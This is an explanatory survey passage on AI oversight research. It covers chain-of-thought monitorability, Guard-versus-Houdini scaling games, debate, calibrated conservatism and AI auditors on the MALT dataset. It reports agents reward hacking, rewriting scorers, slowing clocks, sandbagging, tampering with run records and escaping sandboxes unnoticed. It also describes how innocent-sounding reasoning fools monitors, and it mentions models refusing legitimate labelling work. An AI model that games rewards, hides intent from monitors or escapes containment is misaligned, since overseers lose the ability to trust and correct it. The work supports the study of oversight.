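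In practice, a developer would struggle to stop training before concealment sets in. The researchers could see the change because they had built tasks that let them check for cheating independently. Without such a check, a developer could not tell whether an agent had stopped cheating or had only stopped mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong pressure on the chain of thought, even if that means worse performance or higher costs. Baker and colleagues call this sacrifice a monitorability tax.

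Weaker pressures may have a similar effect. A developer might reward shorter reasoning to save money, or train the model to write reasoning that is fit for users to see. Even patching the bugs that a monitor finds could favour hacks it misses, although Baker and colleagues saw no evidence of this.

Some researchers would not completely rule out training the chain of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that supervising a model's reasoning steps might be worth the loss of monitorability. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training uses no monitor, so the model gains nothing by fooling one. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, including one trained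 against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

### Measuring monitorability

*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Baker and colleagues distinguish this from faithfulness, which usually means that the written reasoning accurately represents the computation behind an answer. A monitor needs less than faithfulness. To tell whether the agent hacked the tests, it only needs the reasoning to include enough information to settle that question.

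Monitoring can fail because that information is missing or because the monitor can't read it. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons in French and a monitor that knows only English. A better monitor would solve only the second problem. The two can be hard to tell apart, because the information could be present even if every monitor tried so far has failed to find it.

Korbak and colleagues propose several measurements. Researchers can rate how readable the reasoning is, test how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, or alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The most direct approach is to give agents something to hide and count how often monitors catch them.

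METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) takes this last approach. METR, an independent evaluation group, gave agents a main task and a side task to complete without alerting a monitor. For instance, an agent might have to extract a password from another model and copy an unrelated phrase into a file. The monitor received the main task and the transcript but not the instructions for the side task. METR set each alarm threshold so that the monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, which makes the detection rates easier to compare than those from OpenAI's training run.

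More capable monitors caught agents doing side tasks more often, and more capable agents were caught less often. METR measured capability by time horizon, which is roughly the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take humans. When monitors couldn't see the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent finished the side task unnoticed. This supports the claim that more capable models make better supervisors, at least when they can see only the agent's actions.

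Seeing the agent's reasoning helped monitors here as well. When the agent was OpenAI's GPT-5, monitors caught an average of 52% of completed side tasks without seeing its reasoning and 80% when they could see it. METR's list of findings reports a gain of over 50 percentage points, but its detailed results show a gain of 28. Access to reasoning mattered much less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, perhaps because METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, or because the monitors caught it very often even without them.

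Monitors in these tests often saw the suspicious act but found an innocent explanation for it, as GPT-4o had done in OpenAI's training run. In one run, GPT-4o noticed that the agent had downloaded a tool for finding security weaknesses and decided this might be part of the search for the password. GPT-5, a much stronger monitor, mostly failed when the agent could do the side task in its hidden reasoning and only had to slip a short answer into a file. Supervisors of any ability would have little evidence in such a case. METR calls the work early-stage. It used six main tasks and nine side tasks. The agents had not been trained to hide what they were doing and seldom tried anything sophisticated.

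### When the reasoning is the only clue

An average detection rate can hide how much a monitor depends on the agent's honesty. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reported for Science News on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an AI's reasoning is the main clue. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how large this problem can be, using 1,095 recorded reward hacks on command-line coding tasks. About 77% of the hacks were visible in the agent's actions, but the other 23% looked legitimate without the reasoning. For example, an agent that has dropped a required processing step may run a copy command that looks ordinary.

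Shiromani and Richter had a language model rewrite the agents' reasoning to sound like good-faith engineering, leaving every command and output unchanged. They then gave the altered records to a monitor built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its detection rate fell from 98% to 73% on a random sample of hacks, and from 96% to 4% on hacks the researchers had selected for being hard to recognise from actions alone. Some fall was inevitable on the selected hacks because of how they were chosen. A paraphrase that kept the original meaning lowered detection only from 91% to 85%, so editing the text was not enough to prevent detection.

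The rewritten reasoning accurately described what the commands did but was misleading about why the agent ran them, so a monitor that checked the reasoning against the commands found no contradiction. The researchers also told a monitor to distrust the reasoning and judge only whether the commands did the job. Its average suspicion score still fell from 0.84 to 0.14 for identical commands, so the reasoning still influenced it. Showing a monitor two examples of the trick beforehand raised detection to only 20%.

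Live agents did not conceal their hacks nearly as well. Shiromani and Richter told three models to hack 27 tasks, and a monitor calibrated on each model's honest work caught all 127 hacks. It still caught 124 after the researchers rewrote the reasoning. The drop to 4% shows what a skilled concealer could achieve against this kind of monitor, and these agents lacked that skill. In OpenAI's training run, the monitor would have missed at least 35% of the two common hacks without the reasoning, so the vulnerable share can be larger than 23%.

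Some hacks involve no intention that an agent could state. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) classifies OpenAI's coding tasks as explicit and contrasts them with implicit settings, such as multiple-choice questions where an option's position influences the answer. Baker and colleagues similarly found that their monitors did worse on simple hacks that use formatting or trigger phrases to fool a reward model, because an agent can learn these hacks without reasoning about them.

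### Models that need to write less

Evidence from 2026 suggests that the conditions behind OpenAI's result are weakening. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report for AISI based on interviews with 25 experts, concludes that current oversight rests on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode, and identifies more than twenty ways this could happen. Jordan Taylor's summary of the report (2026) describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal for monitoring. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works for tasks where a harmful action is obviously incriminating. The experts disagreed about whether developers will adopt architectures that reason entirely inside the network, which would remove the text that chain-of-thought monitors read.

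Developers' findings changed within the year. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, which is reassuring because concealment requires that control. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) recounts that in September, OpenAI disclosed a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability in GPT-6 Astra. This model could also do a much wider range of tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative.

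In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied what makes models harder to monitor through their reasoning. They tracked how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what the chain of thought contains. Better basic language prediction and some changes of architecture increased what models could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase their control over its contents. Both measures are imperfect proxies, but the researchers expect monitoring to become harder as developers scale models up.

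AISI published its own measurements on 2 December 2026 in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and found that some properties that help monitors were weakening faster than it had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives several of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words, so long reasoning still gives a monitor some protection.

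In another test, AISI asked models to break out of a sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and including them lowers the rate of unnoticed escapes to about 16%. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

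Models also increasingly expect to be checked. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning that they were being monitored.

But reasoning can still expose serious misconduct. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra agents sometimes tried to tamper with records of their own runs, and that their reasoning remained transparent when they did. OpenAI says chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents in the Hugging Face incident too, but it was not running at the time.

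## Oversight games and the capability gap

METR's results suggest that a monitor's success depends on its ability relative to the agent's. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to express this relationship as a formula in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They had language models play games in which one side supervises and the other tries to defeat the supervision, then used the results to estimate how a weak supervisor would do against a much stronger opponent.

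### From win rates to curves

Engels and colleagues call the supervisor the Guard and its opponent the Houdini. They used up to 14 models in each game and paired them in both roles. From the win rates they gave each model two scores per game, one as Guard and one as Houdini, on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's score is E_G and the Houdini's is E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

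With equal scores, the Guard wins half the time. If the Houdini is 400 points ahead, the exponent is 1 and the Guard wins 1 game in 11, or about 9%.

The researchers measured general ability with Elo scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The models' scores ranged from 1103 to 1377. This measure is imperfect because people may prefer an answer for reasons other than the model's ability.

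A curve then links general ability, g, to skill in one role of one game:

- Below a threshold g₁, the model can't really play, and extra ability makes no difference.
- Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises in a straight line, by α points for each point of general ability.
- Above g₂, the model plays as well as the game allows, and the curve is flat again.

Engels and colleagues first tried this on a counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the results showed both plateaus with a slope between them. The upper plateau began once models found the winning strategy. In the oversight games, the researchers fitted a plateau only where the data supported one.

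### The four games

| Game | What the Guard must do | What the Houdini must do | Guard's success at a 400-point gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify and vote out the one Mafia player | Survive until enough villagers are out | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two answers is true after reading an argument between two debaters | Persuade the judge of an assigned answer | 51.7% |
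| Backdoor Code | Say whether a program contains a hidden fault | Add a fault that passes the normal tests, fails on a chosen input and escapes the Guard's notice | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional AI contained in a role-played scenario | Play the AI and escape, in the judgement of a narrator model | 9.4% |

These rates differ from the standard 9% because the 400 points measure general ability, while the Elo formula uses scores for the game itself. Suppose a Guard is 100 points ahead in some game when both sides have equal general ability, and a Houdini gains half a point of skill in that game for each point of general ability. A Houdini 400 points stronger in general gains 200 points in the game, which puts it 100 ahead, so the Guard wins 36% of the time. The rates in the table also assume a chain of intermediate supervisors, explained below, wherever a chain improves the odds.

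Debate has the highest rate because the debaters' scores hardly rose with general ability. This is unsurprising, since ability helps the debater arguing for the truth as much as its opponent. But 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing between two answers. In Wargames the Houdini's score was also mostly flat, and the Guard's rate was low because even weaker Houdinis often escaped.

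Backdoor Code shows the opposite pattern. The Houdini's skill rose steeply with general ability, while the Guard's hardly rose. Even so, the strongest Houdinis tested did not do significantly better than 50% against the weakest Guards. The 10.0% figure depends on extrapolating the Houdini's line beyond the data. All four rates depend on extrapolation to some extent, because the strongest and weakest models were only 274 points apart.

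The researchers' summary, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, adds that the Guard's chances fall to nearly zero at a gap of around 1,000 points.

### What a stronger supervisor gains

The same curves also cover the case where the supervisor is more capable. This case required less extrapolation because strong Guards also played weak Houdinis.

The gain from making the Guard more capable depends mainly on the slope of its curve. A Guard that wins half its games and gains a point of skill for each point of general ability would win 64% with 100 more points of general ability, 76% with 200, 91% with 400 and 99% with 800. The gain shrinks even though the Guard's skill keeps rising, because it has fewer losses left to prevent. With a slope of only 0.2, 400 extra points raise its win rate from 50% to 61%. If its curve has reached the upper plateau, more general ability does not raise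 its win rate.

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the Guard's skill rose with general ability, though it was mostly flat on one of the four Debate question sets. In Backdoor Code, the game most like checking a coding agent's work, Guards of very different general ability had similar win rates against the same Houdini, so a more capable supervisor would gain little there.

Tests on reward hacking also suggest that the gain from a more capable monitor can level off. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tested monitors of three sizes on eight models trained to exploit loopholes in mathematics tasks. Larger monitors did better, but one with 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) was not significantly better than one with 14 billion. Stronger hacking models were also harder to catch. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) detected no link between a monitor's ability and its misses across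 nine models, so ability may not be the main cause of those misses.

Engels and colleagues recommend designing oversight so that the Guard starts with an advantage and benefits more from added capability than the Houdini does. Giving the Guard more information can provide that advantage, as it did when OpenAI let GPT-4o read an agent's reasoning.

### Nested oversight

A developer whose supervisor is too weak might proceed in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes trusted in turn and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and it resembles the chain of helpers in recursive reward modelling. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the Guard, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

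P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps that each succeed 90% of the time all succeed only 59% of the time.

The best number of steps depends on the game. Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill in both roles rises point for point with general ability, and that a Guard is 400 points ahead of a Houdini of equal general ability. The formula then gives these chances of success:

| Number of steps | Final system 400 points stronger than the first Guard | Final system 1,200 points stronger |
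| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 4 | 52% | 17% |
| 6 | 44% | 19% |
| 10 | 31% | 16% |

Nesting raises the chance of crossing the larger gap from 1% to 19%, which is still too low to justify trusting the final system. If the Guard has no advantage at equal ability, each step succeeds less than half the time, and crossing the gap in a single step is always best.

Multiplying the success rates of the steps assumes that failures at different steps are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. If failures tend to coincide, a chain succeeds more often than the product implies. But similar mistakes also make it less useful to pool several supervisors at one step.

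The calculation also assumes that winning a game is enough to make the next model trustworthy. A supervisor that finds a backdoor has stopped one bad program, but it still needs a way to change the model that wrote the program.

### From games to reward hacking

The researchers can check who won each game by running the program on the input that triggers the fault, looking up the true answer to a debate question, or asking the narrator whether the AI escaped. A developer training an agent on a flawed reward often has no such check, and so would not know a supervisor's success rate.

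The Houdinis were also trying to beat a supervisor. A model can hack its reward without trying to do that, and OpenAI's agent often wrote its plan where the monitor could read it. This makes the games harder for the supervisor than much ordinary reward hacking. But nobody trained the Houdinis against the Guards, so they had no chance to discover the Guards' particular weaknesses over thousands of attempts.

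The Guards in Backdoor Code saw the program with its comments removed and had no access to the Houdini's reasoning. More capable Houdinis won more often because they more often produced a working backdoor, but a working backdoor was no more likely to fool the Guard if a more capable model had written it. The steep curve therefore mostly measures programming ability and provides little evidence about whether stronger agents hide their work better. The score also doesn't account for false alarms.

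### Debate with weaker judges

Debate has a larger body of evidence than the other games because researchers proposed it as an oversight method in 2018. Its proponents hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one against an equally capable opponent looking for flaws. A weak judge could then supervise strong systems by deciding which of them argued better.

Whether debate helps depends on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser arguing for one answer did not help. The starting accuracy was low because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2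 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, but that fall was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives a possible reason for such differences. In its version of debate, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker judge decides whether it is correct. Debate helped in three of five model pairings, in which the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it. Where debate helped, judges accepted incorrect solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This error matters most for reward hacking, since training reinforces whatever the judge accepts. A single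 critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

The critic here is itself a supervisor, so the result supports using a supervisor more capable than the judge. But the judge still has to tell sound criticism from criticism that is merely persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 369 people, who read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding jargon or length. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so rewrites not selected this way might have less effect.

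The most direct evidence on reward hacking comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker judge's verdicts as its reward. Without a critic, the model learned to impersonate the judge in its answers, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% with a reward based on the correct answers.

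Kenton and colleagues had to limit the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every time by writing more, so it had started to hack the judge. A weaker judge was also persuaded sooner.

### Trusting the system under review

The Guards in these games knew that an opponent was trying to beat them. Someone supervising a generally reliable agent mostly sees good work and may come to expect it. To study this expectation, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language, before and after consulting the model.

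People were right 55% of the time before consulting a model and 71% afterwards. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. Reading the model's arguments for both answers beforehand did not improve accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people grew more confident in a model's answers after checking them online, even when the answers were incorrect.

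Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were right less often. The combination may have done well partly because people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy works less well as models come to know more than their supervisors.

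High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a supervisor helps unless it exceeds the accuracy of accepting everything the agent produces. If an agent does honest work in 95 of 100 runs, accepting everything is 95% accurate but catches no reward hacks.

### Calibrated conservatism

Another approach is to limit how often a system causes harm without first establishing how good its supervisors are. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, do this by making the system more cautious after each failure. Their method works as follows:

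1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. One of the options is a cautious default, such as doing nothing.
2. Several weaker overseers score every action. The penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for the default.
3. The system takes the action with the highest value of U − λΔ, where λ controls how cautious it is.
4. After each action, the system learns the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. It then adds η(ℓ − α) to λ, where α is the target rate of harm and η sets the size of the adjustment.

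With a target of 5% and η = 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless actions therefore offset one harmful action, which pushes the system towards one failure in 20 actions.

Overman and Bayati prove that the average loss from step 0 to step t is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/(t + 1)

where λ₀ is the starting value of λ and λ̄ is the level at which the system always chooses the default. If λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 3 and η = 0.3, the limit for a 5% target is 16% after 100 actions and about 6% after 1,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires the default to be harmless and every other action to have some penalty.

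The researchers tested the method on 300 real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each issue, with different amounts of effort, and half the time the researchers secretly told it to put a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored each patch in ten separate runs, with access to only the patch and four random files from the project.

| Selection method | Patches chosen with a vulnerability | Issues solved |
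| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the least thorough patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept close to its targets, but most of the safety came from choosing the cautious patch more often, rather than from the overseers' skill at finding vulnerabilities. Suppose a developer ignored the overseers, chose the most thorough patch at random 9% of the time and otherwise took the least thorough. On the averages in the table, about 5% of the chosen patches would contain a vulnerability and 13.5% of the issues would be solved. The method solved 14.3%, which is two or three more issues out of 300. Better overseers would let the system take more of the useful actions at the same rate of harm.

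In a text-based adventure game with five Haiku overseers and a 10% target, ethical violations occurred at a rate of 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The average reward was 49 with oversight and 54 without. The method also adapted well when the researchers raised the share of sabotaged patches from 20% to 80% partway through a coding test. Its failure rate stayed within about two percentage points of the target, while an adjustable majority vote went well over it.

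Reward hacking creates a problem for the fourth step, because the system must learn whether each action was harmful. Overman and Bayati knew which patches contained vulnerabilities because they had asked for the vulnerabilities. They show that the guarantee holds despite delays and random errors in this feedback. But a hack that nobody discovers would count as harmless and make the system less cautious. They also warn that a limit on the long-run rate poorly suits rare catastrophes, because a single failure may be too many.

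## AI auditors, detection rates and false alarms

Measuring how often a supervisor catches misconduct requires records in which someone has already established what the agent did. Overman and Bayati had such records because they themselves had asked for the faults, and OpenAI had them for two hacks that a text search could find. METR's *MALT* (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, 2025) provides them for a wider range of conduct. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks, mostly from METR's own test suites, HCAST and RE-Bench. METR had begun using language models to look for cheating in its evaluations and wanted to know how reliable those models were.

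### What MALT contains

METR focused on reward hacking and on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. An agent that sandbags could hide a dangerous ability from the people testing it.

| Content of the transcript | Number | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking: bypassing or ignoring the task's constraints | 103 | Arose naturally |
| Giving up with ample resources left | 32 | Arose naturally |
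| Reasoning about what kind of task it was | 15 | Arose naturally |
| Other conduct, such as hard-coding answers or remarking on being tested | 34 | Arose naturally |
| Sandbagging and similar conduct | 1,505 | METR told the agent to do it |
| Innocent work, checked by a person | 1,014 | Ordinary runs |
| Presumed innocent work, unchecked | 8,229 | Ordinary runs |

Some transcripts have more than one label. METR estimates that about 6% of the unchecked transcripts are mislabelled, so it tested monitors only on the checked ones.

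In one natural hack, an agent had to speed up a script for training a model. It skipped the training and presented the original model as the result. METR found such cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching for telltale words and running automated classifiers. People then reviewed each case. A hack with an ordinary score and no suspicious wording could have escaped all three searches, so detection rates for hacks in general may be lower than those on MALT.

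The sandbagging examples are more artificial. METR told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform without getting caught in its code or outputs. The model's reasoning often mentioned these instructions, so METR had another model edit them out. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR found no natural examples of the most severe kinds of sandbagging.

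### Detection at a 5% false-positive rate

METR's monitors read each transcript in chunks and gave a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. They all used the same prompt, which METR had not tried hard to improve. GPT-5 was the best monitor. METR graded the monitors by AUROC, the same measure Pan and colleagues used for their detectors. Guessing would score 0.5, and the top scores were 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging.

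METR estimated that its staff could cope with a false-positive rate of about 5% during an evaluation. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test a year later in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, prompted by METR's use of AI analysts to investigate the Hugging Face incident. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged and ran two of its original monitors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, alongside the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson did not test whether auditors favour models from the same company, leaving that for later work.

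OpenAI's o3 carried out one hack that every auditor caught. Its task was to build a system that could solve a programming-contest problem in Rust. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader, and it rewrote the scoring function so that every submission passed. It wrote in its chain of thought that the official scorer would now accept everything.

METR describes an equally blatant hack that the monitor, o4-mini, missed in the original tests. An agent had to speed up a program for a graphics chip. It replaced the computer's clock function with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed, so a two-second calculation would appear to take two milliseconds. A comment in the code described shrinking the time the scorer measured. o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers, although all the evidence was in the transcript. METR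 expects better prompts, further training and more capable monitors to reduce such failures substantially.

Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the transcripts. A different prompt would probably have worked, but the results would not have been comparable with METR's. Claude Opus 5 can do similar work, since it was the best monitor in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) at identifying which commands in a transcript were hacks. A developer who relies on an AI auditor has to plan for refusals, because each one leaves a transcript unchecked.

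### What greater ability bought

The 2026 test comes close to the arrangement Amodei and colleagues proposed, in which the supervisor is more powerful than the agent. GPT-6 Astra is much more capable than o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The auditors could read the agents' actions and, where METR had kept it, their reasoning. Nobody had trained the agents against these auditors, though the sandbagging agents had instructions to avoid getting caught.

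Even so, the best detection rate for sandbagging barely changed, from 78% to about 80%. The rate for reward hacking rose from 87% to nearly 100%. According to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, GPT-5 caught 98% of the reward hacks. GPT-5 was already METR's best monitor in 2025, so much of the improvement probably comes from differences in the sample or set-up rather than from newer models. The dataset has only about 100 reward hacks, so a handful of transcripts can move the rate by several points.

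Sandbagging may be harder to detect because the transcript contains less evidence of it. A reward hack usually leaves traces in the code, while a deliberate failure can look like an honest one. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, monitors did worse on sandbagging but about as well on reward hacking. The reward hacking result comes from few runs and differs from OpenAI's, in which access to reasoning helped a lot. METR advises against relying on transcripts to catch sandbagging, which may show up only when someone compares an agent's performance across many tasks.

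*Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that compares monitors more cleanly. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, matched orders with delivery records and saw a score equal to the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. It could also fail honestly, for example by recording a wrong quantity. Another copy of the same model and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then read the same records of 60 runs, including 14 with attempted hacks and 35 honest failures.

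| Monitor | Hacks caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, told to flag anything that inflates the score | 4 | 0 |
| Llama, told to flag only the two known tricks | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini, told to flag anything that inflates the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, one for each known trick | 14 | 1 |

Changing Llama's prompt made it miss fewer hacks but raise more false alarms. Gemini was better at telling hacking from failure, although 14 hacks are too few for a precise estimate. The fixed rules, which need no language model, did best.

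Rules can't catch a trick that nobody has thought of, so an intelligent supervisor should be most useful there. Kezendirane tested this with scripted runs in which the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of orders completed while required orders remained unfinished. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 30 runs, much as GPT-4o had excused some of the hacks it noticed. In the second test, Llama flagged all 25 runs when it had the full record, but its explanations described things the agent had not done. A reviewer who checked those explanations might well have dismissed the alarms.

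Results also vary between datasets. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six fairly cheap models on 5,021 responses from six sources, including MALT. At the same alarm threshold, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35% for GPT-5 Nano. The four strongest models tested on all six sources were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, the two sources in which agents used tools over many turns, than on the others, and their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. Transcript length may not be the cause, because the sources differ in many other ways. But Quan and colleagues had excluded the longest transcripts, and Kezendirane cites a 2026 finding by Martin and Roger that leading monitors missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after a very long stretch of harmless activity.

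Specialised training can partly replace general ability. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and uncover behaviours the researchers had planted. The trained auditor matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6. The first two reward schemes failed because the auditor hacked them, by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and included targets with nothing to find. Without those targets, the auditor raised too many false alarms.

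### Why most alarms can be false

A false-positive rate of 5% applies to innocent runs, which usually far outnumber the hacks. Take a million runs, of which 1% contain a hack, and a monitor with a 95% detection rate:

1. There are 10,000 hacks, and the monitor flags 9,500 of them.
2. There are 990,000 innocent runs, and the monitor flags 5% of them, or 49,500.
3. The monitor therefore raises 59,000 alarms, of which 9,500, or 16%, are real.

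In general, if p is the share of runs that contain a hack, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the precision, or share of alarms that are real, is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

The following table changes one number at a time:

| Runs with a hack | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Real catches | False alarms | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 95% | 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
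| 1% | 100% | 5% | 10,000 | 49,500 | 17% |
| 1% | 95% | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1% | 95% | 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| 10% | 95% | 5% | 95,000 | 45,000 | 68% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |

Lowering the false-positive rate helps a great deal, whereas even perfect detection would hardly help. A more capable auditor is therefore most valuable here if it can recognise when an AI is not optimising a flawed reward.

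The rows with lower false-positive rates are optimistic because they assume detection stays at 95%, but raising the alarm threshold normally means missing more hacks. METR sees significant room for improvement where only very few false alarms are acceptable. Its monitors also rarely gave scores between 0 and 10, which left few useful thresholds to choose from.

MALT is also too small to confirm a very low false-positive rate. A monitor with a rate of 0.1% would raise about one false alarm among MALT's 1,014 checked innocent transcripts. A monitor that raised none could still have a true rate of up to about 0.3% (the 95% upper confidence limit), which would mean nearly 3,000 false alarms in the million runs.

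A monitor's precision can be much higher on a test set than in use. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks contain a far higher share of misconduct than real use does. About 62% of MALT's checked transcripts contain some labelled behaviour. At that share, 97% of the alarms from the monitor in the example would be correct, compared with 16% when 1% of runs are hacks.

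The real share of runs that are hacks varies widely with the model and the task. Kezendirane cites a benchmark by Thaman in which 13 leading models exploited loopholes in 0% to 13.9% of cases. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches in Hall and Thompson's study, a precision of 40%. A monitor with 98% detection and a 5% false-positive rate would produce that ratio if about 3% of runs were hacks.

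When agents cheat less often, a larger share of a monitor's alarms are false. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) describes a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the share of hacks falls from 1% to 0.1%, the precision of an unchanged monitor falls from 16% to 2%, and the developer still has almost as many alarms to check.

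### A second stage of review

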